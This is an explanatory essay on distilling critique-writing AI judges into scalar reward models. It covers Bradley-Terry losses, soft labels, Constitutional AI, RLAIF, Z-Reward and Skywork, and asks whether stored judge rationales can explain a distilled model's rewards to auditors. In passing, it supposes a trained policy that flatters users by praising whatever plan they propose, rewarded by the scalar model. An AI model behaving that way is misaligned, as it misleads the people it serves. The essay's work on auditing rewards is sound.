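# Distilling critique-writing judges into scalar reward models, and what remains explainable

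## Reward models that write reasons and reward models that return a number

A reward model scores a language model's responses so that developers can train the language model to produce responses that score well. The two main kinds are scalar reward models, which take a prompt and a response and return a number, and generative judges, which are language models that write an assessment before giving a verdict. Judges take far more compute to run, so many developers run a judge once over a fixed set of examples and train a scalar model to reproduce its verdicts, a procedure called distillation. The scalar model then supplies the rewards, and the judge's written assessments are stored in a log.

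### The training loop

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the usual training procedure to InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI trained in 2022. Developers first teach a raw language model to answer questions instead of just continuing text. They then collect preferences between pairs of answers and train a reward model on them. Finally, they use the reward model to improve the language model, now called the policy, with reinforcement learning.

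In each round of that last stage, the policy writes several responses (rollouts) to a prompt, and the reward model scores each one. The training algorithm then makes the responses that scored above average more likely and the others less likely. The next round begins with the slightly changed policy.

Suppose the prompt asks how long to boil an egg so that the yolk stays runny, and four rollouts score 1.2, 0.4, 0.9 and −0.5. The average is 0.5. Subtracting it leaves 0.7, −0.1, 0.4 and −1.0, and these differences are the advantages. In its simplest form the update to the policy is

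$$\Delta\theta \propto \sum_i A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

Here θ is the policy's parameters, x is the prompt, y_i is the i-th response, A_i is its advantage, and π_θ(y_i | x) is the probability that the policy assigns to that response. The gradient term gives the direction to move the parameters to make the response more likely. The advantage sets how far to move, and a negative advantage reverses the direction. Algorithms used in practice add refinements, often including a penalty that keeps the policy close to a frozen copy of the initial policy.

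A response usually gets only one reward, at its end. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) defines this as a reward of zero at every token (a word or piece of a word) except the last. The whole update from a response of several hundred words therefore depends on a single number. For some tasks, a simple program can compute that number, for instance by running tests on code. Reward models cover tasks with no such check, such as giving advice or striking the right tone.

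### How a scalar reward model produces its score

To build a scalar reward model, developers take a language model and replace the layer that predicts the next token with a linear layer that has one output. *RRC* (2026) describes the standard construction and calls these models "discriminative", the field's other name for them. The network processes the prompt and response together and produces a final hidden state, a long list of numbers computed from the whole text. The linear layer multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get the reward.

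The weights come from training on pairs. The method rests on the Bradley-Terry model, an older statistical model of paired comparisons, in which every item has a hidden strength and the chance that item i beats item j is i's share of their combined strength. If each strength is written as e raised to a score, that chance depends only on the difference between the two scores. Training the reward model to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible then gives this loss for one pair:

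$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

The symbol x is the prompt, y_w the preferred response (the winner), y_l the rejected one (the loser), and r the reward model's score. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Logarithms are natural.

In one pair of egg responses, response A is "Six minutes in boiling water, then straight into cold water." Response B is longer and warmer. It congratulates the user on a great question, explains how to lower the egg in gently, recommends eleven minutes, and ends with a tip on peeling. A is labelled the better response. The reward model currently gives A 1.2 and B 0.4, a difference of 0.8. Since σ(0.8) is about 0.69, the model assigns a 69% chance to the labelled preference, and the loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37. If B had been labelled better, the same scores would have given a loss of about 1.17.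 Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss over many thousands of pairs, which raises the scores of preferred responses relative to rejected ones.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same loss as scores of 1.2 and 0.4, and nothing in the formula ties the scores on one prompt to the scores on another. This does no harm in the training loop above, because subtracting the group's average removes any constant. But it makes a single reward hard to interpret, since a score of 1.2 does not by itself mean that a response is good. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) advises treating such scores mainly as rankings unless someone has checked their calibration.

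### How a judge reaches a verdict

A generative judge keeps its next-token layer and produces text. The simplest kind is an ordinary language model with instructions. Lambert reprints a well-known set of instructions from MT-Bench, a test of chat models. The judge must compare two responses on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, ignore their length and order, explain its judgment briefly, and end with a verdict of A, B or a tie in a fixed format that a program can extract.

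Other developers train a judge specially, as the chip maker NVIDIA did for the model in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). The judge works through the strengths and weaknesses of two responses, then gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and the pair a ranking from 1 to 6. NVIDIA also trained this judge by reinforcement learning. The reward penalizes the judge for missing the reference scores and for breaking the output format, but it doesn't grade the reasoning.

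For the egg question, a judge's output might look like this (an invented example):

> Response B is friendlier and covers more of the steps. But its eleven-minute cooking time sets the yolk hard, and the user's only request was a runny yolk. Response A leaves out peeling, which is minor here. Verdict: A.

The rationale is everything before the verdict. The scores 1.2 and 0.4 express only the same preference. A reader can't tell from them that the cooking time decided the verdict, or that B earned some credit for its manner. A scalar model that had only learned a bias towards short answers could return the same two numbers. That bias would show only on another pair, such as a long correct answer and a short wrong one.

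That readability is the clearest advantage of judges, but it is less settled whether they also judge better. Lambert observes that they tend to score lower than scalar models on reward-model benchmarks, but Liu and colleagues find that judges usually do better on some reasoning tasks when both kinds start from the same base model. Model size seems to explain part of the disagreement. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), scalar models were better at 7 to 8 billion parameters but gained little up to 70 billion, while judges improved substantially between 7 and 32 billion.

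A judge's accuracy on a fixed test set is a poor guide to how well it works in training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) covers judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters in online direct preference optimisation, in which the judge labels fresh pairs of the policy's own responses and the policy trains on those pairs, with no separate score. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on fixed data, but judges that answered outright usually produced better policies. Written reasons therefore give a developer something to read, but may not give a better reward, at least at these sizes.

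### Why developers replace the judge

Language models generate text one token at a time, with a separate pass through the network for each token, so a 500-token rationale takes 500 passes in sequence. A scalar reward model needs only one pass over the finished response, so it takes considerably less compute than generating text, as *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains. In the measurements Liu and colleagues collected, the difference ranges from about fivefold to well over a hundredfold.

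A slow judge matters because training calls it so many times. Liu and colleagues calculate the compute needed for rewards in reinforcement learning by multiplying the number of training iterations, the prompts per iteration, the rollouts per prompt and the compute per score. In NVIDIA's run for *Nemotron 3 Nano*, each step used 128 prompts with 16 responses apiece, or 2,048 responses. Because the judge compares responses two at a time, covering every pair would have taken 120 comparisons per prompt and 15,360 per step. NVIDIA instead arranged the 16 responses in a circle and had the judge compare each one only with the next, which cut the count to 16 per prompt and 2,048 per step. At that rate, a run of a thousand steps would still need about two million reasoned comparisons.

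Some developers still accept the extra computation to get a better training signal. NVIDIA, for example, went back to comparing all pairs for a later model in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026). But *AgentOmnia* (2026), which covers training models to carry out multi-step tasks, lists reward computation by judges among the main bottlenecks as that kind of training grows.

Distillation is the usual way to cut this bill. In general it means training one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The student is typically smaller and cheaper. In the classic version the student learns from soft labels, which are the teacher's probabilities for each possible answer instead of just its top choice. The loss is the cross-entropy

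$$H(q, p) = -\sum_z q(z) \log p(z)$$

where z runs over the possible answers, q(z) is the teacher's probability for an answer and p(z) the student's. Say the teacher puts 0.8 on egg response A and 0.2 on B. A student whose scores imply 0.69 and 0.31 has a cross-entropy of about 0.53. The lowest possible value is about 0.50, and the student reaches it only by matching the teacher's 0.8, which would take a gap between its two scores of about 1.39 instead of 0.8. A soft label thus records how decisive the preference was as well as its direction. It still contains nothing about boiling times.

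When a generative judge is distilled into a scalar reward model, the student learns the teacher's judgments but not its written rationales, because it outputs only a number. In *Z-Reward* (2026), an example from image generation, the teacher reasons about a picture before scoring it, and the student learns to match the teacher's distribution over scores without writing the reasoning. This saves compute because the judge runs once for each labelled example, before reinforcement learning starts, instead of on every rollout. Judges are also cheaper than human labellers. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or more, and one from a strong language model less than a cent.

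Some large developers have chosen not to distill their judges into scalar reward models. The Chinese company DeepSeek dropped scalar reward models for *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). On tasks that a program cannot check, the policy acts as the judge, following written criteria, and DeepSeek trains it to judge and to answer at the same time. Zhipu AI, another Chinese developer, combines fixed rules, reward models trained on outcomes and generative judges in *GLM-5* (2026), reasoning that judges are harder to exploit but give noisier scores. In systems like these, at least some rewards still come with a rationale.

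### The question that distillation raises

A developer who distils the judge ends up with a scalar model that computes rewards and an archive of rationales that the judge wrote about other responses. Suppose the finished policy has a bad habit, such as praising whatever plan the user proposes, and an investigator finds that the scalar model gave those flattering responses high scores. The scalar model outputs no reasons for its scores, but the archive contains thousands of plain-language reasons from the judge whose verdicts trained it.

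Once a student has replaced the judge, the judge's stored rationales explain the rewards only if three conditions hold. The rationales must state what produced the judge's verdicts. The student must score responses for the same reasons, although it was trained only on the verdicts. The archived examples must also be close enough to what the policy later wrote. The policy keeps changing, and, as Pan and colleagues point out, its responses move ever further from the reward model's training data.

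## How a judge's verdicts are turned into a scalar reward model

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced this kind of distillation at Anthropic in *Constitutional AI*. They wanted an assistant that would decline harmful requests and explain why, without having people label harmful answers to train it. They kept the usual training procedure, except that a language model replaced crowdworkers in comparing pairs of responses for harmlessness, following a short list of written principles (the "constitution"). People still supplied the labels for helpfulness. A preference model (Anthropic's name for a scalar reward model) then learned from the language model's choices. The paper uses the word "distill" for this stage.

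### How Constitutional AI produced its labels

The judge received a conversation, two responses marked (A) and (B), and one principle. A typical principle was to choose the response that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. The prompt ended with "The answer is:", and the researchers recorded the probabilities the model assigned to (A) and (B) as the continuation. They rescaled the two probabilities to add up to one and used them as a soft label. This basic version of the judge wrote no rationale.

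The researchers drew one of 16 principles at random for each comparison, because a mixture produced a more robust preference model than a single principle did. The mixture also makes the labels harder to explain afterwards. Two similar pairs could be labeled under different principles, and the preference model was trained on both labels without any indication of which principle produced each. Identifying the principle behind a label would require a log of the draws.

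In another version, the judge reasoned before choosing. The researchers replaced the raw language model with one they had already trained to be helpful, because it wrote better reasoning, and prompted it to think step by step. On 438 test comparisons, this made the larger models markedly better at picking the right response. But the model usually named the winner at the end of its reasoning, and once the name was in the text, it gave that option a probability close to 1. As a result, the soft labels were nearly the same for narrow wins and obvious ones.

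Bai and colleagues clamped the probabilities, moving any value outside a fixed range to the nearest end of it. This took less compute than sampling several chains of thought for each pair and averaging the results, which could have recovered the lost gradations. Clamping to between 20 and 80 percent helped slightly. The narrower range of 40 to 60 percent helped more, and they used it for the main results. Without clamping, the finished policy gave more extreme responses.

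To match a label of 0.99, the student needs a gap of ln(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6, between its two scores, while a label of 0.6 requires a gap of only about 0.4. Nearly all the raw labels were close to 0 or 1, so the clamp must have turned nearly all of them into 0.6 or 0.4, preserving which response won but almost no information about how clearly it won.

The preference model was trained on 182,831 comparisons labelled by the judge and 135,296 labelled by people. Bai and colleagues valued written reasoning partly because it made the AI's decisions explicit during training, but they also warned that automated supervision could obscure how decisions are made. Both points apply to their own pipeline, because the judge writes out its reasoning when it labels the data, but the preference model that then supplies the harmlessness rewards does not. The paper describes a public repository of principles,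 example prompts and model responses, but doesn't mention an archive of the reasoning behind the labels.

### One label from start to finish

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) at Google describe a recipe that keeps both the rationale and the soft label. They used it for summaries of Reddit posts and for helpful dialogue, but for harmless dialogue the judge gave its preference without writing a rationale. The judge was the large version of Google's PaLM 2, and the student and the policy both started from the smallest version.

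The developer first collects pairs of responses. For summaries, the Google team used 92,000 pairs that OpenAI had already gathered. The two responses in a pair often came from different models. A full record of this stage would include the prompt, both responses and the name of the model that wrote each, but the student gets only the prompt and the responses.

Next, the developer prompts the judge. For summaries, the developer defines coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, and asks the judge to explain which summary is better. The judge's rationales averaged 61 tokens. The developer can log the whole exchange, including the exact instructions, the judge's version, the order of the two responses and the rationale, but the student receives none of this information.

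The developer reads the verdict by adding the rationale to the prompt, appending "Preferred Summary=", and looking up the probabilities that the next token is "1" or "2". The developer rescales these into a preference, then repeats the process with the responses in the opposite order and averages the results, because judges tend to favour one position. The large PaLM 2 model picked the same position both times for 18% of pairs, and the smallest did so for 56%.

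This example applies the method to the egg question from the previous section, using invented numbers. In the first run, response A, the short one with the right cooking time, comes first. After writing its rationale, the judge gives "1" a log-probability of −0.12 and "2" a log-probability of −2.32, which are probabilities of 0.887 and 0.098. Other tokens share the small remainder, so dividing 0.887 by the sum of the two gives 0.90 for A. In the second run, B comes first. The judge writes a new rationale and gives "1" (now B) a log-probability of −1.25 and "2" (now A) −0.40, and the same calculation gives 0.70 for A. The average of the two runs is 0.80, so the label is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B.

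That one label has two rationales behind it, and they may disagree. If the second run had put only 0.4 on A, the judge would have preferred whichever response came first, but the average of 0.9 and 0.4 would still be 0.65 for A. The log would then contain one rationale that probably supports A and another that probably supports B. Something like this must have happened in the 18% of pairs where the large model favored the same position in both runs. An investigator who looked up only one of the two rationales could find a reason for preferring the losing response.

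Averaging does not fully solve the problem of extreme probabilities, which led Anthropic to clamp them. One rationale that Lee and colleagues print begins with the verdict that the second summary is better, and after such an opening the token probabilities are likely to be extreme. Averaging softens the label only where the two runs disagree.

In the same printed rationale, the judge wrongly faults the first summary for stating that the author's girlfriend has graduated from college, when the summary mentions her "lack of college graduation". A reader of the log can catch this error, but the student can't detect it, because the training example has the same form whether the reasoning behind it was sound or confused.

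Keeping the rationales would have cost little. Lee and colleagues estimated that a label from the judge cost about 6 cents, compared with 67 cents for a human label, at the prices of the time. By their figures, generating the judge's written text accounted for about an eighth of the 6 cents, and processing the long prompt twice accounted for the rest.

### Training the student and putting it to work

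The student scores each response separately, and training compares the gap between its two scores with the label. Let Δ be the student's score for A minus its score for B, and q the judge's probability for A. The cross-entropy for the pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -q \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-q) \log \sigma(-\Delta)$$

and its derivative with respect to Δ is σ(Δ) − q, the student's probability minus the judge's. In the egg example the student starts with scores of 1.2 and 0.4, so Δ is 0.8 and σ(Δ) is 0.69. The derivative is 0.69 − 0.80, or −0.11, and training widens the gap. The push fades as the gap nears 1.39, where the two probabilities match. If the student is already more confident than the judge, the sign flips and training narrows the gap.

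So for each pair, the judge contributes only the number q to the student's training. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) explains that the student's network computes an output at every token of a response, but the standard recipe uses only the one at the last token. The same paper notes that preference labels usually come from human annotators, a carefully prompted language model or both. The student is trained on these labels without any information about which source each came from.

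During reinforcement learning, only the student scores the rollouts, so the run's log contains prompts, rollouts and scores. The runs in Constitutional AI used the prompts from the labelled data plus another 965,442, so the preference data contained no comparisons for about three-quarters of the prompts. Even for the remaining quarter, the policy wrote new responses.

It is hard to tell from the Google experiments whether rationales made for a better student. The team compared labels made with a one-line instruction and no reasoning against labels made with detailed instructions and a rationale. The second set matched human preferences slightly more often (78.0% against 76.1%). The student trained on it was less accurate on held-out human preferences (74.2% against 77.9%), yet human evaluators preferred the summaries from the policy trained with it 59% of the time. The comparison changes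 the instructions and the reasoning together and covers just two policies, a limit that Lee and colleagues acknowledge. Still, it suggests that a student's accuracy is a poor guide to how well it will work as a reward.

### Other targets for the student

A soft preference is one of several targets that a student can learn to match, and many developers use a less informative one. *RM-Distiller* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which calls distillation from language models standard practice, observes that most existing methods use the judge only to name the better response. This hard label sets q to 1, which changes the derivative for the egg pair from −0.11 to −0.31. The derivative never reaches zero, so training keeps widening the gap between the two scores, even when the judge's decision was close.

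A score margin contains more. The judge gives each response a score s, and the student learns to reproduce the difference:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = \big( (r_A - r_B) - (s_A - s_B) \big)^2$$

If the judge scores A at 4 and B at 2, the target gap is 2. If the student's gap is 0.8, the squared-error loss is (2 − 0.8)² = 1.44. A pair with scores of 3 and 1 would give the same target, so the student learns how far apart two responses are but not how good either one is.

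A developer can also pass on the judge's absolute ratings by having the student predict a probability for every possible score of a single response. The table shows an example of each kind of label for the egg question.

| Training target | Label for the egg question | What the student can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard preference | A is better | Which response won |
| Soft preference | 0.8 for A, 0.2 for B | Also how sure the judge was |
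| Score margin | A is 2 points better | Which response won, and by how much on the judge's scale |
| Score distribution | For A alone: 10% on a score of 3, 60% on 4, 30% on 5 | How good the response is, and how unsure the judge was |

### Z-Reward: distilling a full score distribution

*Z-Reward*, published in June 2026 by a group at Alibaba and Nankai University, is the clearest recent case of this last kind of distillation. Its models rate images generated from text prompts on a scale of 1 to 5 for realism, aesthetics, physical plausibility and how well they match the prompt. The teacher has 27 billion parameters and the student has 9 billion.

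As the previous section described, the teacher reasons before it scores, and the student learns to match its score distribution without reasoning. The researchers trained the teacher partly by reinforcement learning, with rewards for expected scores close to human ratings, and partly by fitting its score distributions to those ratings directly. The student's training objective is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[ D_{\text{KL}}\big( q_T(s \mid p, I, d, \rho_T) \,\|\, q_\phi(s \mid p, I, d) \big) \right]$$

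where p is the prompt, I the image, d the quality to rate, s a score and ρ_T the teacher's reasoning trace. The teacher's distribution is q_T and the student's is q_φ. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, D_KL, measures how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's and is zero when they match. It differs from the cross-entropy only by a term that the student cannot change, so it pushes the student in the same direction.

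Suppose the teacher assigns probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 to scores of 3, 4 and 5, while the student assigns 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The divergence is about 0.05. The reward is the average of the distribution, which is 4.2 for the teacher and 4.0 for the student. The average preserves differences that a written score would round off. A teacher that had to write a whole number would give 4 to both an image worth 3.8 and one worth 4.2.

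The trace ρ_T appears only on the teacher's side of the objective. If the teacher could have reasoned about an image in several ways and reached different scores, even a perfect student would predict the average of those scores rather than reproduce the judgment that followed from any one stored trace.

On images that the group's own annotators had rated, the teacher agreed with human preferences on 89.6% of pairs and the student on 88.6%. The researchers also trained the 9-billion-parameter model in other ways:

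| Training of the 9-billion-parameter model | Output tokens per score | Agreement with human preferences |
|---|---|---|
| On human scores, without reasoning | 1 | 74.6% |
| To imitate the teacher's reasoning | about 750 | 83.1% |
| By the teacher's own training method, with reasoning | about 750 | 84.0% |
| On the teacher's score distributions | 1 | 88.6% |

The student that writes no reasoning outperforms both versions that reason, with a tiny fraction of the output. The researchers suggest that imitating reasoning worked less well because of how they taught it. The small model wrote its own reasoning, and the teacher's feedback on each token depended on how likely the teacher would have been to write that token. This training can only improve reasoning that the small model produces, and the model may never produce good reasoning to improve.

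*Z-Reward* argues from these results that reward models need not copy how their teacher reasons. Deployment requires only scores, so "they need to reproduce how a reasoning teacher judges." The evidence supports this as advice on getting accurate rewards with little compute. It is also a warning for anyone who hopes to explain the rewards, because a student can come within a point of its teacher's accuracy without any training on the reasons.

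The student's similar accuracy also doesn't establish that it judges like the teacher. Both percentages measure agreement with people, and the paper does not report how often the two models agree with each other. The teacher is wrong on 10.4% of pairs and the student on 11.4%, so they could disagree with each other on anywhere from 1% of pairs, if their errors overlap as much as possible, to almost 22%, if they never err on the same pair. The researchers also concede that training the teacher directly on human ratings left its scores only weakly connected to its reasoning in what they describe as a minority of cases.

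The group successfully used the student as a reward to improve an image generator, by a more direct route than the training loop described earlier. Because the student's score is a smooth function of the image, they could compute how each change to the generator would alter the score and adjust the generator accordingly. Annotators then compared images from before and after on 400 prompts, without knowing which was which. The net preference for the optimised generator (the share of prompts on which it did better minus the share on which it did worse) was 41.3%. The researchers expect the method to carry over to text, but their experiments cover only images.

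### Practice in 2025 and 2026

For language models, the best-documented large example is a family of eight scalar reward models from the Chinese company Skywork, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes training them on 26 million pairs with hard labels and the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. The pairs came from more than 40 public datasets, and the main work was deciding which existing labels to trust.

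People checked a small part of the data, and several language models judged a further part. Each judge received up to eight similar pairs that people had already labelled. It also received notes on the pair it was judging, which covered the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what a good response needed, and a guideline for deciding. The team used repeated answers from each judge to settle on its verdict, then merged the judges' verdicts into one label.

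Judges working alone matched the human labels on 75% of objective pairs and 63% of subjective ones. When given guidance and similar examples from humans, they matched 93% and 84%. In an early test, filtering the data with unaided judges raised the student's average benchmark score by only 0.1 points. Many of those judges, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now far behind the best models, so human help may well make less difference today.

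Much of Skywork's data cannot have a rationale from its judges because no judge looked at it. In the large-scale stage, the team kept a pair as it was whenever an earlier reward model agreed with its existing label, and used the judges only for the rest. In another check, about 5 million pairs passed without any new labelling or notes. Labels that no judge reviewed come from a public dataset and were approved by a scalar model that gives no reasons. Where judges did vote, the paper describes the models, the notes and the voting, but its account of the labelling does not mention storing or publishing what the judges wrote. The nearest substitute is the guidelines, which state what should decide a pair but don't include a judge's account of what did.

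The Skywork researchers remark that preference data supplies two responses but does not record how they actually differ, which leaves it unclear what a reward model learns. Late in the project, they considered having language models describe the difference in each pair to help choose which pairs to annotate first, but decided that running them on millions of pairs would be too expensive.

The finished models take little compute to run and work well as rewards. In Skywork's own test, reinforcement learning with one of the 8-billion-parameter models raised a small Llama model's average on four chat benchmarks from 33.2 to 40.9. Other developers have adopted them too. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe from September, takes the rewards for its human-preference stage from another 8-billion-parameter Skywork model and adds a penalty for length. Its prompts come from an Anthropic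 dataset that includes human preferences, but the training doesn't use those preferences.

*Rufus-Air* also reports that the scores were noisy and that a higher score did not always mean a better response. The reward model could not reliably check whether a response met a complicated set of requirements, so the developers left out prompts that called for following detailed instructions or carrying out multi-step tasks. They could find these weaknesses by testing the reward model, but to learn why a particular response scored well, they would have needed the records of a labelling process that another company had run more than a year earlier.

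Some developers still use written reasoning. As the previous section described, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI keep judges in the training loop for at least some tasks. In *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a single model that can give a verdict in its first token or reason first, and it reasons only when its confidence is low. This cut the number of tokens by 22.5%, far less than the drop from 750 tokens to one in *Z-Reward*, but the model still writes a rationale specific to the responses for harder verdicts.

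## What an auditor can ask about a reward before and after distillation

An auditor who asks why a response earned its reward may want to trace where the labels came from, read the standard the judge had to apply, read a reason for that one reward, contest that reason, or change the standard and see the rewards change. A judge that stays in the training loop can support all five, at least in principle. Replacing it with a student model barely affects some of them and removes others.

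| The auditor wants to | While the judge is running | Once the student has replaced it |
|---|---|---|
| Trace the provenance | One log entry per reward, with the judge, instructions and response | Records of the labels, the student's base model and its training |
| Read the standard | The instructions in the judge's prompt | The same instructions, which the student has never read |
| Read a reason for one reward | A rationale about that response, if the judge writes one | Only rationales about other responses |
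| Contest the reason | Check the rationale's claims, then rerun the judge | Dispute the score, or edit the response and rescore it |
| Change the standard | Edit the instructions | Relabel the data and retrain the student |

### Provenance and the written standard

Questions about a reward's provenance survive distillation best. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes traceability as the ability to work back from what a system did to the components, settings and choices behind it. For a running judge, one log entry per reward is nearly enough to do this. A distilled student needs a longer chain of records, because its scores depend on the whole labelled dataset, the language model it started from and the training settings. A careful developer can keep all these records, but they don't show which labels mattered for a given score, because training blends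 the influence of all the labels into the same weights.

The written standard also survives distillation, but its connection to the rewards becomes indirect. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two models that take a developer's safety rules and a piece of content as input, then classify the content and show their reasoning. OpenAI contrasts them with conventional safety classifiers, which have to infer the rules from labelled examples. A scalar student likewise has to infer the standard from its training examples.

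Sometimes even the teacher is not given the full scoring standard. The human annotators for *Z-Reward* worked from a guide with at least 15 example images for each of five score levels on four qualities. The images alone would take about 307,200 tokens, too many for a reward model's context, so the researchers trained the teacher on the annotators' scores instead. An auditor can read the guide to learn what the annotators had to look for, but neither the teacher nor the student was given all of it.

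### Reasons, objections and changes

A judge kept in the training loop can write a rationale for each response it scores, but it doesn't have to. Lee and colleagues also tested a version of their method without a student. The judge rates each rollout from 1 to 10, and the reward is the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. Evaluators preferred this version's summaries 60% of the time over those from a policy trained with a student distilled from a judge of the same size. The reward is computed directly from the judge's probabilities, so it doesn't require a written rationale.

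Written reasons can also be too generic to help. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) examined 25 statements that online platforms filed under EU law to explain why they restricted content. Of these, 18 had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule. A rationale that calls one response "clearer and more helpful" would have the same defect, because it would fit almost any pair of responses.

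Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define contestability as providing information that someone affected by a decision can use to demand its revocation. The information only has to show a serious possibility of error, enough to trigger a review. A training reward doesn't affect anyone in this way, so the challenger would be an auditor or a developer. A rationale gives them claims to check. For instance, if they notice that Google's judge misread the phrase "lack of college graduation", they have grounds to run that comparison again.

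After distillation, an auditor can still show that the student reward model gave a bad response a high score, and can also test what affects the score. For example, the auditor could delete a compliment from a response, score it again and see how far the reward falls. The result is a counterfactual explanation, which states how an output would have changed if the input had been different. Finding one does not require access to the model's inner workings.

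Huang and Grote point out that such tests can miss the combined effect of several features if they change only one at a time. A hiring model might still reject an applicant if only their race or only their sex were different, yet accept them if both were. But ten suspect features have 1,023 possible combinations to test. A student is easier to test this way than a judge because it can score each edited response in a single pass.

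Distillation's biggest drawback is that it makes the standard harder to change. When the judge itself gives the rewards, an edit to its instructions applies from the next reward onwards, and an auditor can use the edit to test whether the judge follows them. If the developer adds a rule against flattery and flattering responses keep their high rewards, the judge is not following the rule. OpenAI reports that an internal tool of this kind lets it update safety rules faster than it could retrain a classifier, although safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total compute in some recent launches.

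To change the standard a student was trained on, the developer has to relabel the data and train again. At Google's estimate of 6 cents a label, relabelling its 92,000 summary pairs would have cost about $5,500. Finding suitable data may be harder than paying for the labels. If the old and new standards rank every stored pair the same way, the new student will be trained on the same preferences as the old one.

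### A record of the label and an explanation of the score

A stored rationale documents what a judge wrote when it compared two responses and preferred one of them. A causal explanation of a reward has to identify which features of the response produced the student's score, so that changing those features would have changed the score.

Brandes uses an invented dataset example to show how people read too much into such records. Annotators disagree over whether to label an item "medical device", and a reviewer decides by applying the project's labelling rules. In a good record, the reviewer would note that the label holds for this release under this version of the rules, and that it does not establish that the product is legally a medical device. Without that limit, later readers tend to take "accepted" to mean "true". People make a similar mistake when they treat a rationale about one pair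 as the reason for a later reward.

A record can also be wrong about why a decision was made. Brandes observes that any check that reads only the record gives the same result for a true record and a false one of the same form. To find out whether the stated grounds were the real ones, an auditor needs outside evidence, such as a second record that the decision-maker does not control.

Archived rationales often justify the student's scores, which can make them seem to explain more than they do. A justification gives reasons to accept a decision, while an explanation describes how the decision was made. "Eleven minutes sets the yolk hard" justifies a low score for an answer about boiling eggs, even if the student scored it low only because it was long.

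European data protection law makes a similar distinction for automated decisions about people. In a 2025 case over a credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied. According to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations*, the court added that providing an algorithm is not enough, and that it could be appropriate to state how far different personal data would have changed the result. The ruling does not cover training rewards, but under its test a judge model's old rationale would not explain the distilled model's score, because it describes a procedure that another model applied to another case.

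### The argument from the archive

The three conditions for explaining a student's rewards from the archive are the premises of an argument:

1. The rationale states what produced the judge's verdict.
2. The student reproduces that verdict for the same reason.
3. The logged cases cover the response that the student is now scoring.

Therefore, the rationale explains the student's reward.

Each premise can fail while the other two hold. The judge may have preferred an egg answer because it came first, then written a rationale about cooking times. Or the judge may have decided on cooking times, while the student learned to prefer short answers. Or both may have relied on cooking times in the logged pairs, but the policy now opens every answer with praise for the user, which no logged response did and no rationale discusses.

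The premises can also hold for some responses and not for others. If each of the three held for 90% of responses, and their failures were independent, all three would hold for only about 73%.

### Three students with the same log

Even if the student agreed with the judge on every pair, that would not be enough to support the second premise, as the small example below shows. Agreement is what developers usually measure. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) notes that benchmarks for judges and reward models report agreement with human preferences but reveal nothing about the computation behind it.

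Suppose a student scores responses on just two features, accuracy a and length l:

$$r = w_a\, a + w_l\, l$$

In every training pair, the winner is one unit more accurate and one unit longer than the loser. Every rationale in the log cites accuracy, and all of them are faithful. If the student puts weight w_a on accuracy and w_l on length, the winner's score exceeds the loser's by w_a + w_l on every pair. Any student whose weights add up to 2 therefore gives the winner a probability of σ(2), or 0.88, and has a loss of 0.127. Now suppose the policy writes two new responses, one of which is one unit more accurate and one unit shorter than the other. The more accurate response's score minus the other's is w_a − w_l.

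| Weights (accuracy, length) | Probability for the winner in training | Training loss | Probability for the accurate response in the new pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.88 | 0.127 | 0.88 |
| (1, 1) | 0.88 | 0.127 | 0.50 |
| (0, 2) | 0.88 | 0.127 | 0.12 |

The log is identical in all three cases. It correctly explains the first student's scores and partly explains the second's, but it is wrong about the third's, because that student ignores accuracy altogether. More informative labels for the pairs would not distinguish the students, because all three would have exactly matched a soft label of 0.88 or a score margin of 2 from the judge. Absolute ratings of single responses could distinguish them, but only if accuracy and length varied independently across prompts.

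The student's final weights depend on its starting weights. Because the loss depends only on the sum of the two weights, each step of gradient descent changes both by the same amount and leaves their difference unchanged. A student that starts at (1, −1) reaches (2, 0), one that starts at (0, 0) reaches (1, 1), and one that starts at (−1, 1) reaches (0, 2). The student's score gap on the new pair equals this difference, so training on this data doesn't change it.

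Real students start from language models that already have biases. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained two reward models on the same 77,000 preference pairs with the same settings, one built on Meta's Llama and the other on Google's Gemma. They had each model score single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Compared with the Gemma model, the Llama model ranked words about individual achievement higher and words about relationships lower. The difference shrank early in training and then levelled off. In further experiments, mitigating it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. An archive of rationales for the 77,000 shared pairs would have been the same for both models, so it could not by itself have explained the difference.

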